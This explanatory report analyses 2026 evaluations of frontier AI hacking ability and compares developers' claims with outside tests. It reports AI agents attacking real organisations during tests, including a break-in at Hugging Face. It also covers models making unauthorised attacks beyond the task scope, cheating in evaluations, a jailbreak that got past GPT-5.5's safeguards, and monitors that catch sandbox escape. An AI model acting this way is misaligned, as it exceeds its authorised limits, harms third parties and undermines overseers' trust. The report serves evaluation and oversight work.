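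AISI had deep access to the three models it tested on Zero Energy, its hardest range, but all three came from OpenAI. The results allow a comparison between OpenAI's summer and autumn models, but they don't show whether OpenAI leads its rivals. Readers who know only that two OpenAI models "beat" the range could easily assume that other companies' models had been tested and failed.

AISI hasn't explained why it tested OpenAI's models first. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped some testing after incidents involving Claude. Anthropic later allowed outside cyber tests again, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. That pause and the White House's request may both have contributed, or OpenAI may have had a model ready when the range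 was ready.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that the models AISI tested without safeguards were not commercially available in that form. To estimate what an ordinary subscriber could do, testers would need a second score with the safeguards on.

Suppose safeguards cut a model's success rate from 60% of attempts to 6%. Someone who could try ten times would still have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent, though the developer might notice the repeated requests and close the account. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer reacts as well as on the two success rates. AISI's headline figures don't measure the developer's reaction or the success rate with safeguards on.

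### What CAISI publishes about American models

CAISI has not published most of its evaluations. The reports on individual models that it has released since 2025 are mostly about Chinese models and include American models largely for comparison.

| Publication | American models with named results | Tests of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pre-release test with AISI, 2024 | o1 | Cybench |
| Results published with Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss | CVE-Bench and Cybench |
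| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among others | Exploit development and competition problems |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, joint with AISI | None in the text | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" |

The reports contain information about American models, including some of the strongest of their time. But CAISI chose the tests to assess a Chinese rival, and the results don't fully describe any American model.

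The report on Kimi K3 mentions four closed-weight models that finished "The Last Ones" but leaves out their names. Of the four, AISI's posts from the spring name only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so at least two are anonymous. The best result of the four, seven out of ten, doesn't appear in those posts. Outsiders can't place that result on a trend line without the model's name and release date, even though it would be one of the most useful points on it.

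AISI has used anonymous data before. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted that the institute had published two detailed evaluations but had tested 22 anonymised models, with attackers making 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards. They succeeded against every model. Anonymous results can support a general finding like this, but they can't show which developer is improving or how quickly.

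In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the executive order. Gizmodo, summarising the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. His office later made the request that kept new models from AISI. CAISI was expected to keep testing and share its findings inside the government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor CAISI responded to Gizmodo's requests for comment.

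If CAISI did receive such an order, it still published some reports. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, before the White House had finished the framework, and the report on GLM-5.3 followed in September. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the pause may have been shorter or narrower than the Journal's sources suggested. Either way, the public record since June contains much more about the Chinese models CAISI tested than about unreleased American ones.

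This affects how to read the lag between American and Chinese models, which CAISI measures from one public release to another. The American government may have had access to the stronger model for a month before its release, and the developer for longer. A published lag of four months could therefore mean that American officials had a model five months before anyone could download a Chinese model of equal ability. Defenders inside the government may have somewhat more time than the published lag, provided they use the early access to find and fix flaws.

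### How independent are the testers?

Irregular's commercial ties to developers give it a reason not to embarrass its customers, but they can also get it better access than a tester without them would have. Irregular credits OpenAI with making the depth of its GPT-6 Astra evaluation possible. It also published results that OpenAI's critics could use, including zero-days in widely used software and a judgement that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Any bias is probably more in what Irregular chooses to test and publish than in its numbers.

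Irregular reports that Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, which leaves open whether another developer's model had already solved it. The report gives scores for only one other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see how much OpenAI has improved since its last model but not how it compares with its competitors.

Irregular also withholds technical details of the flaws Astra found, because people may still be running the affected products, so outsiders can't check how hard a flaw was to find, whether it was new, or how widespread the affected software is. Irregular's hidden flags are good evidence that an attack worked, but not that the flaw was new. Irregular could publish the details once the makers have fixed the flaws.

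METR has fewer commercial ties, but it also depends on developers for access, and a company that disliked a report could refuse to cooperate next time. Government institutes face the same pressure under voluntary agreements, but a government can also put pressure on a company in ways that a non-profit can't. AISI argued in October 2024 that state testers can also use national security expertise that others lack.

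Government testers are independent of AI developers, but governments have interests of their own. The American administration wants to show that American models lead, and AISI can argue more strongly for public money when models look dangerous. These interests are a reason to value cases like GLM-5.2, where two governments and a private company reached similar conclusions using mostly different tests. They don't show that either government's testers have distorted a result.

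### AISI's pause and its new rules

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It stopped the related runs on 28 July and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

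The pause lasted about nine weeks. In the summer, AISI estimated that time horizons for the past year's models had doubled every 67 to 91 days with the smaller token budget. At that rate, they would have grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 during the pause. AISI continued some work on new models, publishing a study of GPT-6 Astra in simulated settings on 28 September. But between the spring models and Zero Energy, its only published range results are from the summer's joint test of Kimi K3.

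AISI may also have lost the use of a set of runs, since its account of the incident includes no scores from them. The evaluation compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, accounted for 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for the remaining 44. It could have been a rare comparison of several developers' models on the same two ranges.

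The scores might have been hard to use anyway, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. A failure in such a run is weak evidence of inability, since the agent may have given up on a route that would have worked. AISI has since added checks that tasks are correctly specified and that models can solve them by the intended route.

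AISI also made two changes that affect future scores. Agents no longer get internet access by default, and staff must justify granting it. Tests are now monitored as they run, and the monitoring can flag or block actions outside the agreed scope.

Before the pause, agents could download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws, as a human attacker would. Without the internet, they rely on what they learned in training and on the software that testers provide. A model might therefore do worse on an old range than its predecessor did, even though it's better at hacking. Even a small loss on each step can matter. In the simple model of "The Last Ones" from the section on network attacks, a 98.4% chance of getting past each of the 32 steps gives a 60% chance of finishing. If losing the internet cut the chance per step to 97.4%, the chance of finishing would fall to about 43%.

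Testing without internet access could also make scores more accurate, because CAISI found models looking up solutions to public tasks online. The first effect is probably stronger for a private range like "The Last Ones", because there should be no published solution to find.

The three OpenAI models can still be compared on Zero Energy, because all of them worked offline. The new rule makes their success a little more impressive, since the Astra models had to build or repair tools they might otherwise have downloaded. But it undermines comparisons between results from before and after the pause. To make those comparisons, AISI would have to rerun some of its older models under the new rules, as Irregular recommends when test conditions change.

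AISI's time horizons may be less affected than its range results. The institute said in August that it was building detailed network controls into its ranges and already used such controls in all its other evaluations. But it also described open internet access as standard in its cyber testing, so it's unclear how much internet access the models had on the narrow tasks used to estimate the doubling times.

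Developers and other testers changed their rules too. After its own incidents, Irregular paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards to the environment. According to Captain Compliance, Anthropic introduced a classifier that monitors for models probing the test environment or trying to escape from it. The classifier can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person.

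When such a system ends a run, testers have to decide how to count it. METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and got three very different time horizons depending on how it counted those runs. Future results from AISI and Anthropic would be easier to interpret if both published how many runs their monitors stop.

AISI also plans to have METR review the August incident independently, though the two had not agreed on the scope when AISI announced the review. METR has the right expertise, but AISI is one of its donors, so a reviewer without that tie would be more convincing.

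### How much should testers give away?

The best argument for withholding information concerns flaws that nobody has fixed. If Irregular described the database flaw that Astra found, attackers could use it before the maker patched it. Readers would gain little by comparison, because they can follow the trend without knowing where the error is. This argument applies to the technical details of particular flaws while people are still exposed to them, but not to success rates, token budgets or the names of released models.

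Testers also have good reasons to keep the tests themselves private. Developers could train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and future scores would then partly measure memory. Governments have another reason if a test reveals which attacks they consider most dangerous or which systems they are least able to protect. But testers could still describe the kinds of task, how many there are and how they are scored. AISI does this for its narrow suite, and the description hasn't made the tasks useless.

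Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold results, but testers still have to take it seriously. A developer doesn't want competitors to learn about an unreleased model, and under a voluntary system it can stop sharing models with a tester who reveals details. Forcing publication could therefore leave the public with less information than it has now. Most of this concern disappears at release, when the model's existence and price become public. Testers could agree in advance to publish that day or soon after.

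The same goes for the White House's wish to secure American systems before foreign testers see a new model. A few weeks' head start could help if officials use it to fix flaws. But AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre to prepare British defenders, so delaying its tests also delays protection for an ally whose companies use much of the same software. AISI may also find problems that American testers miss. The administration's reversal in October suggests that it came to think the harm from the delay was too great, or at least that the benefit didn't justify the quarrel.

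People who want more openness can point to practical harm from the present arrangement. British ministers told businesses that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, and outsiders still can't trace that number to a published calculation. CAISI's unpublished tests of American models might confirm AISI's doubling times or show that they depend on AISI's choice of tasks. In June, OpenAI, which has secrets of its own to protect, called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

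A sensible compromise would be for testers to withhold the tasks and the details of unfixed flaws, but publish the rest after the model's release. For each result, they would list the model's name and checkpoint, the token budget, the number of attempts, which safeguards were on, whether the model had internet access, and who could review the report before publication. AISI already publishes much of this for some models. If CAISI did the same for the American models it has tested, outsiders could check the trends the two governments report against each other without learning how to attack anything.

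## Do the developers' own accounts agree?

Developers know more about their models than any outside tester does. They have every checkpoint, can turn off their own filters, and can test for as long as they like. But they choose which results to publish and decide for themselves when a model has become dangerous. Outside results mostly support the developers' claims about hacking ability, but give much less support to their claims about how safely the models behave.

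| Model | Developer's claim | Outside result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | From 27% to 76% on OpenAI's hacking-competition problems in three months of 2025 | Irregular saw the best models go from near zero to about 60% on hard narrow tasks in the second half of 2025 | Yes, on a steep rise |
| Mythos Preview | Better at building exploits than every other model Anthropic evaluated | Far ahead of GPT-5.5 at completing exploits, about level with it on AISI's narrow tasks | Yes for exploits, but the lead doesn't extend to all hacking |
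| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% on ExploitBench | Unnamed top American models averaged 76.2% in the governments' test | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra, ability | "Critical", OpenAI's highest hacking level | Took over Zero Energy in every completed run, but no success against Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | Mostly |
| GPT-6 Astra, behaviour | OpenAI's most aligned model | More unauthorised attacks than Sol in AISI's simulations | No |
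| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | Level with American models two months older | Eight months behind, according to CAISI | No |

### What OpenAI means by "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company watches for and what protection each level of ability requires. According to the news digest Particle News, a model at the "High" level for hacking could produce working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy break-ins at companies. Particle News also reports the rise from 27% to 76% in the table, which came shortly before OpenAI warned that its next models might reach High. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

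A model reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened".

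On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it decided that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later.

### The test scores behind the rating

OpenAI's most quoted figure is Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for Sol. Lee and Brumley (2026) designed the benchmark because earlier tests counted a crash as a successful exploit and so did not measure the hard part, which is turning a crash into a working exploit. Their benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

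The scoring is generous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and gets credit for every step it reaches in any attempt. If it runs its own code in one attempt, it gets full marks for that flaw. A model with a 50% chance of doing this on each attempt would have more than a one-in-four chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI also suspects that memorization inflated the result, because all 41 flaws are public. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it took control through a different one it recalled. A remembered exploit could earn full marks on several tasks if the old version of Chrome's engine used in each still contains the flaw.

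The company therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's drop from 100% to 39% is weak evidence of how much memory had helped it, because OpenAI changed the measure as well as the flaws. The new score counts only full code execution, and it must be an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and a few may be impossible to exploit fully.

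Sol's 5.5% also needs a correction. A footnote in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes it to the benchmark's 300-turn limit. Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

ExploitGym is a stricter test, with 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel. Wang, Schiller and their colleagues on the *ExploitGym* paper include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several universities. In OpenAI's runs, models got no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge checked that they had used the intended flaw. Astra solved 42.4% and Sol 30.3%.

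The table compares the two models on all of these tests and three others that OpenAI ran. For the recent flaws, it uses Sol's corrected score.

| OpenAI's test | Task | Sol | Astra | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws | 78.5% | 100% | |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploit 20 new flaws | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
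| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Reverse-engineer 262 programs | 55.9% | 88.0% | 5.8 |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 programs like those OpenAI uses internally | 4.5% | 45.5% | 17.5 |

The size of the improvement depends on the test. Sandbox Bench has so few targets that its factor is very rough, and the uncorrected 5.5% would have given a factor of 11 instead of 4.9. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra's odds were about 3.5 times Sol's on the suite of real products and 3.9 times on the simulated attacks, both well inside OpenAI's range. Leaving aside the perfect score, OpenAI doesn't seem to have exaggerated how much better Astra is than Sol.

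### Did OpenAI and CAISI use the same ExploitBench?

The tasks appear to be the same, since OpenAI, the two governments and Epoch AI all describe 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Epoch dates all the flaws to 2024 or later, but one that OpenAI mentions has a catalogue number from 2023. The mismatch is more likely due to imprecise dating than to a different set of flaws.

The scores are less comparable than the tasks. UK AISI and CAISI report 41 samples for 41 flaws, which suggests one attempt at each, while OpenAI takes the best of five. OpenAI also changed its scoring after Sol's release, which raised its scores slightly. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the top American models averaged 76.2% in the governments' test. That is close to OpenAI's 78.5% for Sol, but nobody has said which models are in the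 average, and taking the best of five attempts should have given OpenAI a noticeably higher score for an equally capable model.

The governments ran their test in July, before Astra's release, so it can't confirm the 100%. CAISI also allows only 300 messages per task. If a similar limit halved Sol's score on the recent flaws, CAISI's scores for the strongest models may be too low as well.

### What counts as "hardened"?

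The best evidence for the Critical rating comes from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. They could stop it for safety reasons but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. If someone opened a prepared web page in the browser, Astra could run commands on the computer itself. In a second test, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

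AISI says its Zero Energy results support the Critical rating. Irregular, by contrast, concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI repeats this finding in its own system card, so the company evidently doesn't regard it as a contradiction. The three testers attacked very different things:

| | OpenAI's expert tests | Irregular's FrontierCyber | AISI's Zero Energy |
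|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A browser and an operating system | 226 challenges on real products | A simulated company network |
| Protection | Official browser release, hardened system settings | Varies, with the browser's sandbox off in the published case | Strong controls, but some Windows protections off and nobody responding |
| What Astra had | Source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself | Varies by challenge, no public internet | Access to the internal network, no passwords and no internet |
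| Result | Working attacks on both | 38% solved, none on "fully hardened" targets | Takeover in every completed run |

The browser tests come closest to a direct comparison. In Irregular's published case, Astra took over the JavaScript engine with the sandbox switched off. In OpenAI's test, it also escaped the sandbox, which is usually the harder part. But OpenAI let dozens of copies of Astra work on one browser for 41 hours, and Irregular doesn't report how much time or how many copies it used. Astra might well have broken into Irregular's hardened targets if given as much time and as many copies as in OpenAI's test.

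Irregular also doesn't disclose how many of its targets were fully hardened. If those targets were the seven challenges in its Elite band, a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular's finding is therefore consistent with a model that sometimes beats hardened systems, as OpenAI's results suggest its model does.

Differing targets and definitions explain most of the conflict, but they don't settle whether Astra meets the definition of Critical. To meet it through exploits, Astra has to break "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's launch post mentions hardened browsers and operating systems in the plural, but the system card describes only one of each. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's engine during the benchmark on recent flaws. Most of its successes in Sandbox Bench involved unknown flaws too, though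 OpenAI doesn't rely on that software for its security. These results show that Astra can break some well-protected systems by itself, but whether they amount to "many" is a matter of judgement.

Zero Energy fits the other route to Critical better, since AISI gave the models only a goal and the models did original research to reach it. It is debatable whether the network was a hardened target, because protections were missing and the models had access from the start.

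I would not fault OpenAI for deciding on this evidence.

 To demonstrate "many", the company would have had to break into product after product, and Astra would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

Other developers set different thresholds, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support, compared several of their thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found limited agreement on what counts as security "best practice". Meta's threshold, one of the more testable, is the automated takeover of a company-sized network with up-to-date software and multi-factor logins. Zero Energy comes fairly close to that, though it was small and had missed two months of updates. Amazon's threshold is whether a model would help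 a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, which Astra very probably would.

### Astra's behaviour

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning the most likely to act as people intend. Part of the evidence comes from a test that followed an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while they were supposed to be solving ExploitGym tasks. In the test, OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. Astra never did, while Sol did in 48% of cases according to the launch post, or 56% according to the post two days earlier.

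AISI ranked the two models the other way round. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such actions.

One possible explanation is that Astra learned to avoid the kind of trap OpenAI set without learning the general rule. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to clarify how the bait test relates to Astra's training, and added that the absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. AISI's test is one such setting.

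OpenAI's safeguards have also done worse in outside tests than in its own. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a way of phrasing requests that got past GPT-5.5's protections on every harmful hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the protections, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of prompts, whereas AISI's testers kept adapting theirs until something worked.

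### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic made the most dramatic claims of the spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. The model's system card reports that Mythos Preview completed every task in Cybench. Anthropic also found that the model beat all the others it evaluated on three exploit benchmarks. Anthropic helped develop one of these, which covers programs that run on blockchains, but outside researchers developed another, ExploitBench.

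Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests, yet OpenAI released it to the public without any such alarm. AISI's results on narrow tasks support the sceptics, since the two models' scores were too close to rank.

In exploit development, by contrast, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 ExploitBench flaws and GPT-5.5 on only one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*. Bugcrowd, a security company that helped create the benchmark, reports two for GPT-5.5. It adds that GPT-5.5 got past the engine's sandbox about half the time, so the model often came close before failing.

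Mythos Preview's lead looks much larger if only complete exploits count. On CAISI's exploit-development scores, which count partial progress, its odds of success are about 1.9 times GPT-5.5's. Counting only complete exploits, its odds are about 31 times as high, or 15 times using Bugcrowd's figure. An attacker needs a complete exploit, so Anthropic had good reason to be concerned about this skill. But the sceptics are right that the lead didn't extend to hacking in general.

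Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, followed in June. Epoch AI describes its improvement on hacking benchmarks as modest, and OpenAI's figures are consistent with that. In OpenAI's comparison on ExploitGym, Mythos 5 scores 28.4% and its successor, Mythos 5.1, scores 30.4%, almost the same as Sol. OpenAI has little reason to inflate a competitor's scores, but it may also put less effort into getting the best results from a competitor's model, so these scores could be somewhat low.

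Google's models are much harder to check. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Test scores can't measure that directly, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the victims defend themselves. Outside results are scarce too, since AISI's hacking studies don't name any Google model. Bugcrowd reports that Gemini, like Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, reached intermediate steps inside the sandbox on ExploitBench. Gemini was then behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the one skill that benchmark tests.

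### Chinese developers

The clearest check on a Chinese developer's figures concerns general ability. DeepSeek and CAISI differ by six months in their estimates of how far V4 Pro lags, but DeepSeek could have reached its estimate by picking tests that suited its model, without misreporting anything.

On hacking, the outside testers at least agree with each other. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same order. Kimi K3 kept a long attack going more reliably than GLM-5.2, but it had no confirmed success on FrontierCyber's challenges, which involve real products. Sol solved 15% of them.

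### A jump or a steady trend?

AISI says the models from April 2026 exceeded its previous trends. But the Frontier Model Forum's executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June that they followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) offers two kinds of evidence for the Forum's account.

One is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models had reached only about 80% by then, but Mythos Preview scored 93% in April, which Meserole calls slightly above the projection.

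Percentages squeeze together near the top of a test, however, so it helps to convert the same figures into odds:

| Date | Score | Odds of success | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 60% | 1.5 | |
| Early 2026 | about 80% | 4 | 2.7 times in about a year |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | 93% | 13.3 | 3.3 times in about two months |

By this measure, Mythos Preview gained more in two months than the leading models had in the previous year. Other scales are also fair, and a few faulty tasks can make a large difference at 93%. But the figures in the testimony fit a jump at least as well as a steady trend. They also measure skill at fixing software, which can improve more slowly than skill at hacking.

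Meserole also cites discoveries of real vulnerabilities. An AI agent found one in a common database in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that summer. Different teams found these flaws with different tools and amounts of effort, so the counts don't form a trend. Almost any larger number in 2026 would have seemed to continue the increase. The counts also cover only finding flaws, while Mythos Preview stood out most for exploiting them.

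AISI's measure is better suited to the question because it compares old and new models on the same hacking tasks, although it can't show how far the new models are above the earlier trend. Models from two developers rose above that trend within weeks of each other, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A quirk of one company's training is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gains.

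Meserole has a point that policymakers could have seen strong hacking models coming, since models had been getting better at finding flaws for two years. But AISI has better evidence on whether growth in hacking ability sped up in April, and that evidence suggests it did.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers can benefit commercially from frightening hacking results. Days after OpenAI warned about Astra, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for vetted defenders, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for those defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for ways to sell more security products. Warnings also make a developer look responsible, and strong scores attract customers who have no interest in hacking.

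A dangerous rating also creates difficulties for the developer. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused work that didn't meet its new security rules, and now monitors every session in which Astra uses tools, which takes a lot of computing power. The version it launched refuses advanced security work, which annoys some legitimate users. A company that only wanted attention could have got it with less disruption. Still, OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning, and it had paused some of the training because of the Hugging Face break-in, not the rating.

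The industry has a reason to play down sudden jumps, since they invite new rules. Meserole took the threat seriously and avoided lobbying for specific policies, but he recommended strengthening existing channels between companies and government instead of creating new ones. The description "on trend" fits that advice but conflicts with the account given by Anthropic, a member of his organisation, which had presented Mythos Preview as a major leap.

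So far, outside testers have contradicted the developers' reassuring claims more often than their alarming ones. They confirmed that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at exploits and that Astra was far better than Sol. They did not confirm that Astra stays within its limits, and AISI's trend doesn't fit the Forum's message that nothing unusual had happened. Confirmation can also come late. AISI published its support for the Critical rating on 1 December, three months after OpenAI released the model.

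## Do the test results carry over to real attacks?

After Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in April 2026, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could break into well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute had known about this problem since at least February 2025, when Ghanem wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that hacking puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly, and described AISI's plan to build ranges that include defensive tools.

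Zero Energy has tools that raise an alarm, but nobody responds when they do. By early December, AISI had not published a result from any range where defenders respond. Other tests fill some of the gaps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI attackers against AI defenders. It also mentions an earlier test in which a system called ARTEMIS searched a university network for weaknesses. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an attack on a copy of the institute's own research platform.

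| Feature of a real network | Test that included it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Responding defenders | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | A human security team |
| Detection | AISI's cloud test | Anyone acting on the alarms |
| Cloud systems | AISI's cloud test | Real data and users |
| Large size | ARTEMIS, on about 8,000 machines | An attacker with something to lose |
| Users | Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Real employees, not simulated ones |

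### Tests with AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without a second AI model defending the network. The defender could tighten settings, watch for intruders and respond while the attacker worked. The attacker had an hour to collect hidden flags on MHBench, an open-source range platform. Without a defender, it collected 67 of 164 flags across eight networks. On two of those networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the most effective defence cut its success from 100% to zero.

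The team also used harder exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains armed forces and governments. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when Claude Opus 4.6 did. In a company scenario, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines without a defender. Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines it took by 45%, to about six. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6, but the attacker still took 11 machines because the model didn't replace compromised passwords and locked itself out.

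These results are good evidence that success on an undefended range can overstate how well a model would do against active defenders. They are weaker evidence about how well AI would defend a real company. On MHBench, Opus 4.6 finished its first round of hardening within 15 minutes, so it may have stopped some attacks by fixing security holes before the attacker reached them, which ordinary maintenance can also do. The study came out before the Astra models. Its team includes people from CYBER RANGES and from Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller model.

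Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult, because better models improve both sides. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports why Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sees an imbalance. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas a defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a botched defensive action can shut down the company it was supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each one. A simulated network has no customers to cut off, so AI defenders can act more freely there than most companies could safely allow.

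### The cost of being noticed

Speed also matters more when there are defenders. Suppose they have a fixed chance *d* each hour of detecting and removing the attacker. If nothing else stops it, an attack that takes *T* hours then succeeds with probability (1 − *d*)^*T*. The table applies invented values of *d* to the two Astra models' median times on Zero Energy.

| Chance of removal per hour | GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours | GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours |
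|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |

Both models had perfect scores on the undefended range, but if an attacker had a 5% chance of being removed each hour, the newer model would be four times as likely to finish. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that a faster attack might be easier to detect.

Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. A criminal gang that attacks hundreds of companies can tolerate losing access to most of them, but a spy who wants to stay in one network for months needs to keep that access. The spy may also lose a valuable zero-day if defenders work out how the attack was done.

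### Tests and accidents on real systems

In June 2026, the NCSC and AISI's parent department, DSIT, warned in *When AI Leaves the Lab* that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance. AISI's cloud test is one attempt at a more realistic test. The institute's engineers attacked a staging copy of their research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud and has the same defences as the live version. Each attack started with an ordinary researcher's access.

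The most capable models linked several flaws to reach data they weren't allowed to see. One model spent less than £150 on tokens to find a five-step route that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced monitor caught some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials. AISI did not test whether a security team would have responded in time, but the result shows that conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed if the monitoring is poor.

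Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants on a university network. This is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses in a large network. But penetration testers work with the owner's permission, so being noticed harms them much less than it would harm a criminal.

The British government has also used frontier models to search its own networks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that one such project, DROMOS, found "hundreds of potential security issues" in live systems, some of them critical. Some of these findings may be overstated. When models reviewed AISI's source code, an experienced engineer found many of the reported flaws less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit.

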